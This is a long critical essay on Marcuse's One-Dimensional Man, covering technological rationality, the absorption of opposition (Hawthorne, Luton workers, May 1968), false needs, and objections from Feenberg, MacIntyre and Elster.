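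Kidd agrees with Marcuse that a new technology is possible, but with Habermas that nature should not be treated as a subject. Feenberg thinks the dispute over nature rests partly on a misreading, since Marcuse wanted engineers to recognise that natural things have potentialities of their own and never proposed "chatting with nature". Even the milder proposal about potentialities does not seem to call for a different science, because an engineer can learn what a wetland needs to survive through ordinary ecological research.

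### Feenberg's reply

Feenberg drops Marcuse's idea of a new science but keeps the claim that technology is political. He begins with efficiency, the ratio of outputs to inputs, which means the same thing in a capitalist country, a communist country and an Amazonian tribe. But before anyone can calculate it, somebody has to decide what to count as an input and what to count as waste or a hazard. If nobody counts the workers' sore backs as an input, a machine that hurts them more and raises the return on capital is efficient. Feenberg credits this point to Marcuse's essay on Weber. It withstands Habermas's objection because it concerns how people use technical reasoning, not the laws of physics.

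Engineers can usually solve a problem in more than one way. Suppose two production lines turn out the same number of cars at the same cost, but management controls the speed of one and the workers control the speed of the other. There is no physical reason to prefer either line, so whoever picks one is making a political choice as well as a technical one. Once the line is running, that choice takes effect every day without anyone having to argue for it again.

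*Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers*, which draws on Marcuse and Feenberg, describes a 2024 study in which researchers worked with 27 freelancers, including writers, designers and software developers, to imagine different AI tools. Most existing tools served one person at a time and prioritized speed, although freelancers often work in temporary teams. The participants worried that the tools would reproduce their work without credit and make it less distinctive. They proposed an "auxiliary AI" that people would direct and that would leave room for "productive friction" between collaborators.

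The freelancers' proposal requires no new mathematics or physics. A developer could use much the same language model in a tool for fast solitary work or in one for slow joint work. To that extent, the case favours Feenberg over Marcuse, who thought that a real change of direction would alter science itself. But it is weak evidence that people can remake designs, because the freelancers produced ideas and not a working product. The researchers also began the workshops by asking for criticism of the present, and they, not the freelancers, describe the results as resistance to technological rationality. The freelancers also do not decide what AI companies build, so even if an alternative design is feasible, there may be nobody with both the wish and the power to adopt it.

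Oraldi thinks that Feenberg's reply refutes only part of Habermas's argument. It refutes the idea that technical reasoning is free of social values, but people in every age may still share an interest in controlling their surroundings, and particular groups may pursue their own interests through the same machines. A dam can protect a whole region from floods, while the choice of site determines which valley is submerged. Oraldi also notes that Feenberg himself keeps a "basic technical relation" common to all periods. Habermas seems right that there is no alternative science for a better society to adopt, and Feenberg seems right that people can build domination into a machine. Marcuse's charge against technology can then stand, but it has to be proved for each machine separately.

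### Domination without a dominator

If machines embody somebody's choices, we should be able to ask whose, but Marcuse thinks this has become hard. Slaves and serfs knew which person they depended on. Marcuse writes that this personal dependence has gradually given way to dependence on the "objective order of things", such as economic laws and the market. A worker who loses her job is told that demand has fallen. Nobody at her workplace wanted that to happen, and the manager who tells her may also be laid off.

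Managers also depend on the machinery they run. In chapter 2, Marcuse contrasts their position with that of Hegel's master and servant, whose relation can change because they struggle for recognition. In the managers' case, he sees only "a vicious circle which encloses both the Master and the Servant". He asks whether the technicians rule or carry out the rule of others who rely on them for plans, and leaves the question open.

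Marcuse's sense of domination is broad enough to include a drought that limits what a farmer can plant, though nobody would call a drought a tyrant. A market or a system of targets differs from a drought because it exists only as long as people keep acting on it. Suppose a country ranks its hospitals by waiting time. Managers press the doctors because the minister watches the ranking, the minister watches it because newspapers print it, and editors print it because readers look for it. Even if all these people privately believed that the ranking makes care worse, the doctors would still be working toward an aim they did not set and could not change, and "domination" seems a reasonable word for their position. People can therefore be dominated when there is nobody to overthrow. As with Veblen's competing firms, they could change things only by acting together.

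In Marcuse's own evidence, however, somebody still holds power. He quotes a 1959 pamphlet by Stewart Meacham, *Labor and the Cold War*, on how the arms race had taken crucial decisions away from responsible officials and given them to technicians and scientists, who dreamed up weapons and then persuaded the military that it needed them. But Meacham also says that these technicians worked for "vast industrial empires" and that their job was to look after their employers' interests. In this account, power has moved from public officials to private companies. Marcuse writes in much the same way in chapter 6 when he mentions "the masters of the apparatus", and when he says that its productivity hides the particular interests that organise it, which implies that those interests exist.

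Marcuse is more convincing when he says that nobody *appears* responsible than when he suggests that nobody is. People who depend on the same machinery do not depend on it equally. An executive with a profit target may be able to choose between raising prices and closing a plant, while the workers at the plant choose neither. It helps to ask who could change the arrangement and what they would lose by doing so. If the minister could scrap the hospital ranking and face only a week of bad press, then talk of an impersonal system mainly protects the minister. But if any minister who scrapped it would lose office, and the next would bring it back, Marcuse has described something real, and replacing the people at the top would achieve very little.

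### When opposition looks unreasonable

Administration of this kind is much harder to resist because it has made so many people richer, and Marcuse's last premise depends on this. Social controls now seem to be "the very embodiment of Reason", he writes, and a person who refuses to go along "appears neurotic and impotent".

In chapter 9, Marcuse gives an everyday example in the first person. He is riding in a new car and enjoying its shine and power. Then he notices that the surface is cheap, that nobody needs so much power and that the car will soon have to be repaired. He reflects that one of the three big manufacturers decided all this, including how soon the car would be out of date, and he feels cheated. But he then reasons that other people have to earn a living, that wages and taxes are high, and that "we have it much better than before". His annoyance fades into a rather pleasant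 feeling. He calls this kind of tolerance enforced, though no one has threatened him.

The driver makes an easily missed mistake when he consoles himself. His complaint compared the car with a better and cheaper one that he believes the industry could have built, but he answers it by comparing the present with the past. As long as output keeps rising, the present will look better than the past every year, and people will have an answer ready whenever someone compares it with what is possible. This convincingly explains how a sensible person talks himself out of a sensible complaint, and it needs no theory of science. It does need output to keep rising, or at least people to keep feeling the benefit.

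Marcuse overstates his conclusion when he writes that "the web of domination has become the web of Reason itself". If that were literally true, he could not have noticed the driver's mistake, and his readers could not see it when he pointed it out. He also calls the rationality of this society "itself irrational", which makes sense only if he and his readers still share some wider standard of reason. His conclusion is more believable as the claim that people habitually settle political questions by asking what will keep the apparatus productive, and seldom notice that they could ask anything else.

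Some people do question technology. Feenberg wrote in 1996 that environmentalists and critics of assembly-line work had been challenging technical designs for twenty-five years. They did not have to reject reason to do so. The argument that a factory should pay for its smoke, for example, is about what to count as a cost, and an engineer can follow every step of it. Marcuse would probably have answered that a factory with a filter on its chimney still has the same owners and makes the same goods for the same purpose, and that its critics might well be satisfied with the filter and stop objecting.

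## How opposition is absorbed

Suppose the factory fits its filter and the people who live nearby stop objecting. If they only ever wanted clean air, they have won. But if they first asked for a binding vote on what the factory could release, and dropped that demand once the air improved, they have no more control than before and have stopped asking for it. Marcuse thought that opposition in rich societies tended to end this way. He wrote that ideas that go beyond the existing order are "either repelled or reduced to terms of this universe". People in power absorb opposition by reducing it in this way. They meet or restate their opponents' demands in the system's own terms, which turns those opponents into supporters or harmless critics.

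### Telling absorption from a win

The company could instead have sued the organisers until nobody dared to hold a meeting. That would have been suppression, because the residents would still have wanted a vote but been afraid to ask for one. If the company had offered to halve the smoke, and the residents had accepted while saying openly that they still wanted the vote, that would have been an honest compromise. If the council had given the residents the vote, the reform would have succeeded, and the residents could have proved it by blocking a new furnace that the company wanted.

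Marcuse has no test for distinguishing these outcomes. A reasonable one is to record what people asked for, in their own words, before anyone answered them, and to check later whether they have it and whether they still ask for it. If they have it, they won. If they don't have it but still ask for it, they may have lost or compromised, but nobody has absorbed them. The evidence points to absorption only if they stopped asking without getting what they wanted, nobody had frightened them into silence, and they stopped because they had accepted something narrower.

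The hardest thing to establish is why the residents stopped demanding a vote, since people also drop demands when they are tired or have been convinced that the demand was a mistake. An investigator could compare the residents with people near a similar factory that offered nothing. If those people gave up just as quickly, the filter probably explains little. It also matters whether anyone answered the original demand. An engineer who talks only about filters has not answered it, whereas one who argues that a vote would close the factory has at least discussed the vote.

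Marcuse mentions West Germany, where the state had outlawed the Communist Party and the Social Democrats had officially given up their Marxist programme. The Social Democrats are a better candidate for absorption than the suppressed Communists, since they dropped their written demands without any threat of a ban. But they had lost three national elections in a row, so they may simply have concluded that voters did not want what they were offering.

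### Work that ties people to the plant

Marcuse first looks for the absorption of opposition in work itself. The worker Marx described used up his body at the machine, and he knew from the pain alone that something was wrong. Newer machines demanded less muscle, though Marcuse still calls repetitive machine work "exhausting, stupefying, inhuman slavery". He also reports that crews in some automated plants fell into a shared rhythm that they enjoyed, and that one worker told a sociologist, "All in all we are in the swing of things."

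Automation also took away some workers' leverage. A skilled worker who controlled his part of the job could bring it to a halt, and Marcuse calls this his "power of negation". Once the machines formed one system, technicians and clerks made up more of the staff, and no single trade could as easily stop production or see itself as a class apart.

Marcuse tends to conflate losing a grievance with losing leverage. A worker whose back no longer hurts may really be more content, but one who can no longer stop the line may be just as angry as before and see no point in showing it. Marcuse lists "increasing impotence and resignation" among the effects of automation, but a resigned worker still wants what he wanted before, so his employer has defeated his opposition without absorbing it.

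The Caltex refinery at Ambès, with its lifelong benefits and its unions willing to postpone wage claims, is Marcuse's best case of workers' real attachment to a plant. But the passage from Serge Mallet that Marcuse quotes, in French, goes on to say that the workers' delegates examined the accounts like conscientious shareholders. They took the French subsidiary's doctored balance sheets at face value, complained about unfavourable contracts, disputed the company's cost figures and made economic proposals. This began to worry management, which had been pleased that the unions would postpone wage claims.

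Marcuse cites the passage as evidence that workers were acquiring a vested interest in the firm, but he does not comment on how it ends. The delegates had only postponed their wage demand, and they had added a new demand that came much closer to asking who should run the company. Someone who expects to depend on a firm until he dies has good reason to care how it spends its money. Mallet hoped that such workers would go on to demand control of industry.

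### Unions and parties

In *Labor Looks at Labor*, a 1963 pamphlet that Marcuse quotes, a speaker describes American unions and arms manufacturers appearing together before Congress to ask for missiles instead of bombers, or the reverse, depending on which contract the company held. The speaker complains that a union that does this cannot persuade missile workers that their employer is a "fink outfit".

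If Congress picks the other weapon, the union members lose their jobs, so on the question that matters most to them that year, they want what the company wants. Their rivals are the workers who build bombers. Even honest, intelligent people at the hearing have no reason to ask whether the country needs either weapon, especially when the threat from an outside enemy seems to have settled that already.

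Whether anyone absorbed a demand here is less clear, since the members wanted work and got it. Marcuse would need evidence that the union had once asked for something else, such as a move into civilian production, and then dropped the demand. Lobbying with a company also doesn't prevent a union from striking against it months later. The case does show how a union can stop wanting to ask certain questions while remaining good at raising wages.

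Many defenders of American democracy argued that business, unions and parties were countervailing powers that kept one another in check. Marcuse agrees that they did, and values this more than his reputation would suggest. He writes that a person is far better off under several competing institutions than under one, since one may protect against another, and that the rule of law is "infinitely safer than rule above or without law". But he objects that these powers "do not include those which counter the whole".

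Marcuse never says what countering the whole would involve, short of a revolution. His objection is more useful if it means that no large party or interest group will take up certain demands, because that can be checked. He says that the leaders of the British Labour Party could hardly save even a modest programme of nationalisation. But in 1960 the party's conference backed a far more radical demand, voting for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. The leadership fought the decision openly and got it reversed a year later, though many of the disarmers went on marching.

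The French and Italian Communist parties fit Marcuse's account better. They had once called for revolution, but by the 1960s they were pursuing a minimum programme within parliament. Marcuse thinks this was more than a tactic, because prosperity had weakened their social base and changed their aims.

### The washroom and the hospital bill

Marcuse's most detailed case comes from the Hawthorne Works of the Western Electric Company, where researchers studied relations between workers and management. The researchers found many of the workers' complaints vague, such as that the washrooms were unsanitary, a job was dangerous or rates were too low. So they translated each complaint into a statement about a particular situation, which the company could act on.

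In Marcuse's account, the researchers restated the complaint "the washrooms are unsanitary" as a report that on a certain occasion a worker had found dirt in a washbowl. The company campaigned against spitting and littering and put an attendant in the washrooms. A worker the study calls B said that the piece rates on his job were too low. His interviewer learned that B's wife was in hospital and he was worried about the doctor's bills. The researchers concluded that his complaint really meant that his earnings did not cover his present debts.

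Marcuse treats these as the same operation, but the results differ. The workers wanted clean washrooms, and the company cleaned them. They lost something only if their complaint was really an indictment of capitalism, which is a strained reading. B, however, had said that the rates were too low, and the rates applied to everyone on the job. Paying his bills would not change them, and the next man with a sick wife would have the same trouble. In Marcuse's account, the interviewer replaced a question about the company with one about B, and nobody tried to find out whether the rates were in fact too low.

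This is the clearest mechanism in the book, and it is easy to recognise elsewhere. A firm that answers complaints about workload with a course on managing stress does much the same thing. Marcuse does not deny that this is kind. He says nothing is wrong with the translation as long as one takes the existing society for granted.

The case is thin evidence that absorption works, though. Marcuse predicts that B "will recognize" that wages in general are not too low once somebody has taken care of the bills, but he doesn't report what B went on to think. Other workers saw through the method. A car worker in *Labor Looks at Labor* says that managers, having failed to stop the unions on the picket line, took up "human relations" to find another way to stop them.

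Marcuse finds the same move in political science. Morris Janowitz and Dwaine Marvick wanted to judge how democratic the American election of 1952 had been. They rejected in advance the older idea that voters give their representatives instructions, calling it unrealistic because few voters had such definite opinions. They asked instead whether two parties had competed vigorously for votes. By that standard the election did fairly well, with more genuine consent than casual observers had supposed. Marcuse objects that they took their standard from the system they were judging, and so could not ask whether manipulation had produced the consent. His objection is fair, although he does not show that it had.

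### Repressive desublimation

Sublimation is Freud's word for redirecting a desire, often a sexual one, into something socially acceptable such as art. Marcuse thinks it also keeps a kind of protest alive, because people who turn an impossible love into a poem know they have given something up, and so they know their society forbids it. In desublimation, people satisfy the desire directly. Marcuse calls this repressive when the satisfaction makes them more willing to accept the society that provides it.

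One of Marcuse's examples is Flaubert's Emma Bovary, whose longings destroy her in a provincial town. He says that her anxiety was fatal because there was no psychoanalyst, and that she would have rejected one as part of the order she hated. A modern Emma would get treatment, and people would no longer see her unhappiness as a criticism of society. Similarly, when people can buy Baudelaire in the drugstore and listen to Bach in the kitchen, works that once stood apart from ordinary life become part of it. Marcuse grants that it is good for almost everyone to have them, and that an unjust society had reserved them for the rich.

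Marcuse makes the same argument about sex. Employers now wanted attractive staff, advertisers used desire to sell, and novelists described orgies in the suburbs. He finds all this more honest than the older literature and "perfectly harmless". He thinks that when people make love in a meadow, the whole setting is part of the pleasure, while in a car desire narrows to the sexual act and becomes more intense. People get more of what they want, but they have fewer desires that their society cannot satisfy.

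The comparison is memorable but isn't evidence, and it is hard to say what demand has been absorbed. Emma Bovary did not ask for a different society. Some people did demand legal contraception or an end to laws against homosexuality, and when they got these things they had won. Marcuse also doesn't think the new sexual freedom makes people deeply happy. He calls their contentment a "thin surface over fear, frustration, and disgust", and warns that a new fascism might draw on these feelings.

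The theory seems to predict that people with the most sexual freedom will protest least. Within a few years of the book, many of the young people who had rejected their parents' sexual rules were marching against the Vietnam War. Marcuse could answer that their freedom was of a different, less commercial kind, but then he would need a way to recognise the pacifying kind before seeing who protested.

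### The affluent workers of Luton

British sociologists were already carrying out a better test of contented workers when Marcuse's book appeared. The Conservatives had won three general elections in a row during the 1950s, each with a bigger majority, and many commentators attributed this to prosperous workers becoming middle class. Goldthorpe, Lockwood and colleagues (1967), in *The Affluent Worker and the Thesis of Embourgeoisement*, doubted this explanation, so they looked for the place where it was most likely to be true. If prosperity had not made workers middle class there, it had probably not done so elsewhere in the country.

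They chose Luton, a fast-growing town with new housing, many newcomers and little of the tradition of the old industrial regions. Their main sample was 229 manual workers from Vauxhall Motors, Skefko Ball Bearing and Laporte Chemicals. All were married men between 21 and 46 who regularly earned at least £17 a week. The researchers interviewed each man at work and again at home with his wife. They also interviewed 54 lower-level office workers for comparison. They published their full results in three volumes in 1968 and 1969.

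The men had not turned Conservative. Of the 212 who could have voted in 1959, 71 per cent said they had voted Labour and 15 per cent Conservative, and their intentions for the next election were almost the same. Most regular Labour voters gave class as their reason, saying for instance that the party stood for working people. The Conservative voters differed from the others less in income than in their family and work connections with office employees.

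*The Politics of 'Affluent' and 'Traditional' Workers in Britain* (1973) questions how much these figures prove. People often misremember past votes to match their present opinions. If some of these men did so, the figure for 1959 is too high, and it is no longer safe to say that they were more loyal to Labour than other workers. The article also cites a man the researchers thought especially typical, who had only ever voted Labour but would "be the first to vote Tory" if a Labour government "started mucking us about".

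Even if the voting figures are right, a steady Labour vote is compatible with Marcuse's view. He never said that workers would become Conservatives, and he thought the two parties offered alternatives within the same system. What the men said about their work is more of a problem for him, because he had argued that the plant itself was drawing workers in. Among the machinists and assemblers whom Goldthorpe and colleagues interviewed, 60 per cent found their work monotonous, and 62 per cent had liked an earlier job better. Asked what kept them at their firm, about two-thirds of the semi-skilled men mentioned the pay, and only one in seven said that he liked the work. Three-quarters of the whole sample worked shifts, and the average week, with overtime, was about 48 to 50 hours.

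These men knew they had given up more interesting work for more money, and they could describe the trade. That is hard to reconcile with Marcuse's remark that satisfied needs can make servitude "perhaps even unnoticeable".

They look more like Marcuse's workers in what they did about it. Goldthorpe and colleagues found no sign that prosperity weakened the men's attachment to their unions, and 38 per cent had joined one only after starting their present job. But few thought of the union as part of a great political movement. They belonged because it benefited them. They often imagined a private way out of the factory, and 37 per cent had seriously considered starting a business, compared with 19 per cent of the office workers. *Whose Left?* quotes the 1969 volume on a shift away from the community and towards the fortunes of the family, but notes that the researchers did not think class divisions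 were disappearing.

Marcuse could reasonably say that such men had no programme for a different society. But the interviews don't show that they had been absorbed, because there is no record of an earlier, larger demand that they had dropped. Later events suggest that a party can change more than its voters do. According to the University of Oxford's *Why the working class voter may be turning away from Labour*, Geoffrey Evans and James Tilley argue that Labour's policies, rhetoric and politicians changed so much in the 1990s that many workers no longer saw it as their party. By 2015 Labour did better among middle-class professionals than among manual workers. If they are right, many workers still wanted a party of their own class after Labour's leaders had stopped offering one.

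### The protests of the late 1960s

In 1964 Marcuse wrote that most people in rich societies could not, in a strict sense, imagine a qualitatively different society, but four years later many people were trying to imagine one. In May 1968 students fought the police in Paris, and millions of French workers went on strike and occupied factories. In the United States students campaigned against the Vietnam War, and black Americans rose up in many cities.

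The French student leader Daniel Cohn-Bendit called the idea that Marcuse was the students' mentor a joke, and said that none of them had read him. *Marcuse, Radical Politics and the New Left*, a chapter by Kellner, quotes this and adds that the writer Jean-Michel Palmier disagreed. If Cohn-Bendit was even partly right, the students did not need a philosopher to tell them that society could be different, which suggests that it was less closed than Marcuse had thought.

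Marcuse responded in *An Essay on Liberation* (1969), a much more hopeful book. He argued that young rebels were developing a "new sensibility", a revulsion against competition, waste and cruelty that went as deep as a physical need. People who felt this way would want things that existing society could not sell them. He still thought most workers in rich countries had become conservative, and he saw students and the people of the ghettos mainly as catalysts who might set off a change they could not complete. Kellner notes that in his more enthusiastic moments Marcuse seemed to treat the rebels as a new revolutionary class. But in a 1968 interview, Marcuse said he still could not "imagine a revolution without the working class".

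The French strikes complicate his view of the workers. Union leaders, employers and the government negotiated a settlement that raised the minimum wage by about a third. Workers at the Renault factory in Billancourt rejected it at first, but over the following weeks most strikers went back, and in June the governing party won a huge majority. This outcome seems to fit Marcuse's account well, since some strikers had called for workers to run the factories but got higher pay instead.

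But strikers who wanted higher pay had won it, and the demand for workers' control did not disappear. One of France's main union federations adopted it as policy in 1970. In 1973, workers facing mass dismissals at the Lip watch factory in Besançon took over the plant and made and sold watches themselves. These workers had not settled for a wage rise. In the United States, too, *Work in America*, a 1972 government study that Kellner cites, found widespread dissatisfaction with dull and repetitive jobs.

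### Whether anything could refute the thesis

A defender of Marcuse can too easily explain any outcome of a protest, either by saying that comfort defeated it or by saying that the concession it won strengthened the system by making it more bearable. Even lively opposition can count in his favour. In *Marcuse's "One-Dimensionality"*, Agger (1988) describes Paul Piccone's idea of "artificial negativity", which holds that capitalism had become so bureaucratic by the late 1960s that it began to make room for critics because it needed their creativity. But if both silence and dissent count as signs of control, the theory no longer makes a definite claim about either.

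Marcuse's standard for real change invites the charge. Kellner traces this standard to the German revolution of 1918, which left Marcuse with the idea that a real revolution changes everything. He therefore saw any reform that stopped short of overthrowing capitalism as cosmetic. By that standard, every successful reform counts as containment, so nothing short of a revolution could disprove the thesis.

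The thesis can be tested by comparing people's original demands with what they got. The March on Washington in August 1963 is a good case because its organisers published a list of demands. They wanted an end to segregation, protection of the right to vote, a higher minimum wage and a large federal programme to employ people without work. Congress passed laws on segregation and voting in 1964 and 1965. The marchers won on those points, and the change was hardly cosmetic for someone who could now vote in Mississippi. They did not get the jobs programme, but Martin Luther King and others kept demanding economic change and organised the Poor People's Campaign in 1968 to press for it. Absorption is the wrong description, because winning some of their demands did not stop them from pursuing the rest.

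Failed protests can count against Marcuse too, because a society that could easily absorb its critics would not need to use force or pressure against them. He says that his society controls people "with Technology rather than Terror", and keeps brutality mainly for those at the bottom. But the students beaten by French police in 1968, and the four shot dead by the Ohio National Guard at Kent State University in 1970, were children of the comfortable majority. Kellner reports that Marcuse himself received death threats, and that pressure from the Board of Regents, which governed his university, made him give up official teaching in 1969.

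The charge of irrefutability therefore fails against the claim that people in power absorbed a particular demand, because that claim can be checked. It is plausible for the European Communist parties, doubtful for Caltex and wrong for the civil rights movement. The charge has more force against Marcuse's general claim that rich societies can hold back qualitative change. A revolution would refute that claim, but he sets no date, so a decade without a revolution proves very little.

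Comparing demands with outcomes also misses cases where people never made the larger demand, because it relies on a record of what they asked for. Marcuse took very seriously the possibility that a society could shape its members' wants so thoroughly that this would happen. A population that had lost the ability to want something else would then look exactly like one that had what it wanted.

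## Pleasant unfreedom and false needs

Marcuse thought that the rich countries of 1964 had come close to producing such a population. He opens his first chapter by saying that "a comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom" prevails in them. Pleasant unfreedom, as this condition can be called, is domination that people find agreeable, partly because it has helped to form their idea of what is agreeable. Someone in this condition can live comfortably, vote and have no quarrel with the government, and would ordinarily count as free.

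The argument has three premises:

1. Powers that individuals do not control make the decisions about life, death and security.
2. The system in which those powers operate also shapes what people want.
3. If a system shapes people's wants and then satisfies them, their satisfaction does not show that they are free.

It follows that contented people can be unfree.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise, since people who have no say over whether there is a war are to that extent dominated, even if they are happy. The other two premises answer the objection that people who are happy with an arrangement have in effect agreed to it. Critics have mostly attacked Marcuse's theory of needs, which belongs to the second premise, and they could be right about it without refuting the first.

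In October 1962 President Kennedy and a small group of advisers spent six days secretly debating whether to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Other Americans heard about the missiles when Kennedy announced a naval blockade on television. Some of the options he had considered could have led to the deaths of a large part of the audience. A defender of American democracy would say that voters had chosen Kennedy to make such decisions. Marcuse's answer is that "Free election of masters does not abolish the masters or the slaves." But people who can dismiss a master have a power that slaves lack, and the risk of dismissal gives the master a reason to behave differently. In 1963, after years of public alarm about fallout, Kennedy signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Control over such matters comes in degrees, and Marcuse would have had a stronger argument if he had said that people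 had very little of it.

He does mean the word "slaves", though. Marcuse takes from the French economist François Perroux the idea that people are slaves if they have the status of an instrument, and that neither obedience nor hard labour makes them so. Marcuse adds that this holds even if the instrument is "a pretty, clean, mobile thing" that chooses its own food and reading.

Marcuse expects readers to object to the second premise on the grounds that he overrates television and radio. He replies that the shaping of people's wants begins much earlier, and that they come to the television set as "preconditioned receptacles of long standing". But every society shapes its members' wants, so he needs to say which kind of shaping makes people unfree. He attempts this with his theory of false needs.

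The third premise is the safest, because it concerns only what counts as evidence. If a teacher sets the exam, coaches the class on the answers and marks the papers, nobody can tell from the marks whether the pupils know any history.

### Euphoria in unhappiness

Marcuse calls the resulting state of mind "euphoria in unhappiness". He grants that the satisfaction may be "most gratifying", and that people really do find their soul in a car or a kitchen. But they can still be unhappy in his sense of the word. Newman (1976), in *Notes on Marcuse's Critique of Industrial Society*, points out that Marcuse elsewhere defines happiness as "the fulfillment of all potentialities of the individual", which a person can lack without feeling that anything is missing. Some of the unhappiness is also other people's, since Marcuse speaks of those "whose misery is the price of his satisfaction".

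Marcuse says pleasure does harm when it keeps people from recognising "the disease of the whole" and seeing the chances of a cure. Similarly, a man with appendicitis who takes enough morphine feels wonderful, but he is in more danger because he no longer has the pain that would have sent him to hospital. But a surgeon can find an inflamed appendix even if the patient doesn't complain, so the comparison holds only if critics can find the social disease without relying on anyone's complaints. They can do this for some of Marcuse's symptoms, since warheads and hungry children can be counted however comfortable people feel, but stunted potentialities are much harder to count.

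Marcuse also gives a plainer account of what comfort does, which doesn't assume that people are secretly unhappy. He writes that rising consumption "reduces the use-value of freedom". Use-value is Marx's term for what a thing is good for, as opposed to its price. Freedom is good for getting things such as safety, decent wages and a doctor. If people get these things anyway, Marcuse sees "no reason to insist on self-determination".

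Tenants with a bad landlord go to meetings. When the landlord fixes the boiler the same afternoon, they sensibly stay at home, and after a few years there is no tenants' association. Nobody has deceived them or planted a desire in them. If they have made a mistake, it is about the future, because the association was also a kind of insurance that they will need when the landlord sells the building. This seems a better explanation of political indifference than Marcuse's claim that people find their soul in their kitchen equipment, and it is easier to test.

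Marcuse says that even if the goods people buy are "bad, wasteful, rubbish", this is no telling argument against satisfying needs. He also does not side with conservatives who said that the welfare state was sapping liberty, because he thought they were protecting an older oppression, under which most people had been free to work or starve. His own complaint is that the welfare state restricts things it could provide: the free time that machines have made possible, the quantity and quality of goods for vital needs, and the intelligence people would need to see that they could govern themselves.

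### What makes a need false

Marcuse defines false needs as those that "particular social interests" impose on individuals in order to repress them, needs that "perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". This definition sets one condition on where a need comes from and another on what it does, but Marcuse does not say whether a false need must meet both.

A need should count as false only if both its origin and its effects meet the definition. In the early twentieth century, American toothpaste companies did a good deal to make brushing a daily habit. They did it for profit, but the habit didn't harm anyone's teeth. If origin were enough, brushing one's teeth might be a false need. Parents who want their own child to get ahead of other people's children may help to keep an unfair school system going, but no company had to teach them to want that. If effects were enough, a good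 part of parental love would be a false need.

He is less definite about true needs. Only vital needs have an unqualified claim to satisfaction, and he lists them as "nourishment, clothing, lodging at the attainable level of culture". The last phrase means that the standard changes with what a society can provide. Piped water was out of reach in a medieval village, but a family without it in Chicago in 1964 lacked something vital. He would rank other needs by the "optimal development" of all individuals, given the best use of the resources available. He says that the resources are calculable, which is roughly true of housing and grain. Development is harder to calculate. Parekh, in *Utopianism and Manicheism*, traces Marcuse's picture of a full life largely to Freud's theory of the instincts, and nobody can derive priorities from that theory as they could from a housing survey.

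Marcuse classes most of the existing needs "to relax, to have fun, to behave and consume in accordance with the advertisements" as false. A man who has spent eight hours on an assembly line does need to sit in front of the television, but he needs it because of the job, and the rest makes him fit for another day of the same work. Marcuse thinks much work of this kind is no longer necessary. If he is right, the job is the main problem and the television only a minor part of it.

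Newman offers a sharper illustration from Reynolds Price's novel *The Surface of Earth*. A black character says white landowners were frightened in 1919 because black soldiers had come home from the army with money and might have bought up land. He says Henry Ford saved the landowners, because everyone spent the money on a Model T. If that had really happened, the car would meet both of Marcuse's conditions fairly well, since a manufacturer encouraged the desire and satisfying it left the land in white hands. But a car also let a black family in the South avoid the segregated streetcar, and leave the county if they had to. Violence, fraud and banks that refused them credit did much more to keep black farmers from land. The same purchase can serve both a person's freedom and someone else's power over that person, and Marcuse's two labels leave no way to record both.

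### MacIntyre's questions

Marcuse asks what tribunal could have the authority to decide which needs are true and which are false. He answers that individuals must decide for themselves, but only "if and when they are free to give their own answer". As long as others indoctrinate and manipulate them, their answer is not their own. He adds that no tribunal "can justly arrogate to itself the right to decide" for them. So under present conditions, neither individuals nor anyone else is entitled to settle the question.

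The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, a former Marxist, thought Marcuse had settled it all the same. Fitzgerald (1985), in *Human Needs and Politics*, quotes the best-known challenge from MacIntyre's short, hostile 1970 book on Marcuse. MacIntyre asks how Marcuse has "acquired the right to say of others what their true needs are", and how he has "escaped the indoctrination which affects others".

The question about escape is the more damaging. Since Marcuse wrote the book, the indoctrination cannot have been total. He might say that his unusual education and two emigrations allowed him to recognize it. That is believable, but a machinist with a sick child and an unhelpful insurance company may also recognize it, from different experience. Once Marcuse admits that the indoctrination is incomplete, he has to treat what ordinary people say about their lives as evidence. The interviews with car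 workers at Luton suggest that it would have been good evidence, since the men could say exactly what they had given up for the money.

The question about right is easier to answer, because someone can call a need false without claiming a right to suppress it, as a doctor does when he tells a smoker that he does not need the next cigarette. Fitzgerald still thinks a politics of needs is dangerous, because people know what they want but may not know what they need, which encourages experts to decide for them. That danger is real, but experts don't have to take on that role, and Marcuse wrote that any tribunal that decided people's needs would be "reprehensible". In the introduction to the book, he also leaves it to the people themselves to judge whether his distinction between true and false holds.

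MacIntyre did not believe him. Reviewing a later book of Marcuse's for The New York Review of Books in October 1969, he argued that the theory turned the majority into passive objects whom an enlightened minority would re-educate, and that this repeated part of the experience of Stalinism. "One cannot liberate people from above," he wrote. His main evidence was Marcuse's 1965 essay "Repressive Tolerance", which recommended withdrawing tolerance from movements of the right. The essay supports much of the charge, since somebody would have to decide whom to silence. *One-Dimensional Man* supports less of it. Marcuse seems to have been both drawn to and ashamed of the old idea of an educational dictatorship, which forces people to be free. In the book he calls it "easily ridiculed but hard to refute", but he then largely refutes it by asking who educates the educators and by insisting that slaves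 "must be free for their liberation before they can become free". In a 1968 postscript to the essay on tolerance, he denied that the alternative to existing democracy was rule by any elite, however intelligent.

A milder version of the complaint is that Marcuse was a paternalist, though not a tyrant. Solinas, in *Sui paradossi della critica esterna*, argues that Marcuse still hoped for a revolution born of poverty, and so came to regard every rise in the workers' standard of living almost as a curse. This overstates the case, because Marcuse exempts vital needs from his criticism and attacks the opponents of social legislation. But he does often write as if the workers' comfort were mainly a problem for the theory. Solinas would start from the desires that capitalism itself stirs up, and criticise it for endlessly postponing their satisfaction. A critic who did this would not have to tell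 people that their desires were false, but would have no objection to a society that satisfied the desires it stirred up, which is the kind of society Marcuse was worried about.

The hardest objection to answer is that Marcuse's argument is circular. People can identify their true needs only once they are free, and they will become free only if they feel the need for it. Marcuse treats this as a practical problem and asks how people who have been the objects of such effective domination can "by themselves create the conditions of freedom". It is also a logical problem, because if the only sign that people are free enough to judge is that they reject what Marcuse calls false needs, no answer they give can count against him. He could avoid this by naming the conditions in advance, such as a shorter working week, honest information and a real alternative to choose, and then accepting whatever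 people chose under them, but he never does.

### Sour grapes

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster found a way to question people's wants without ranking them. He begins with a fable in which a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive, and asks why justice should depend on people's wants when their circumstances have already determined those wants. On a strict utilitarian view, keeping the fox from grapes he doesn't want does him no harm. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, the change in the fox is unconscious. It relieves him of the discomfort of wanting something he cannot have.

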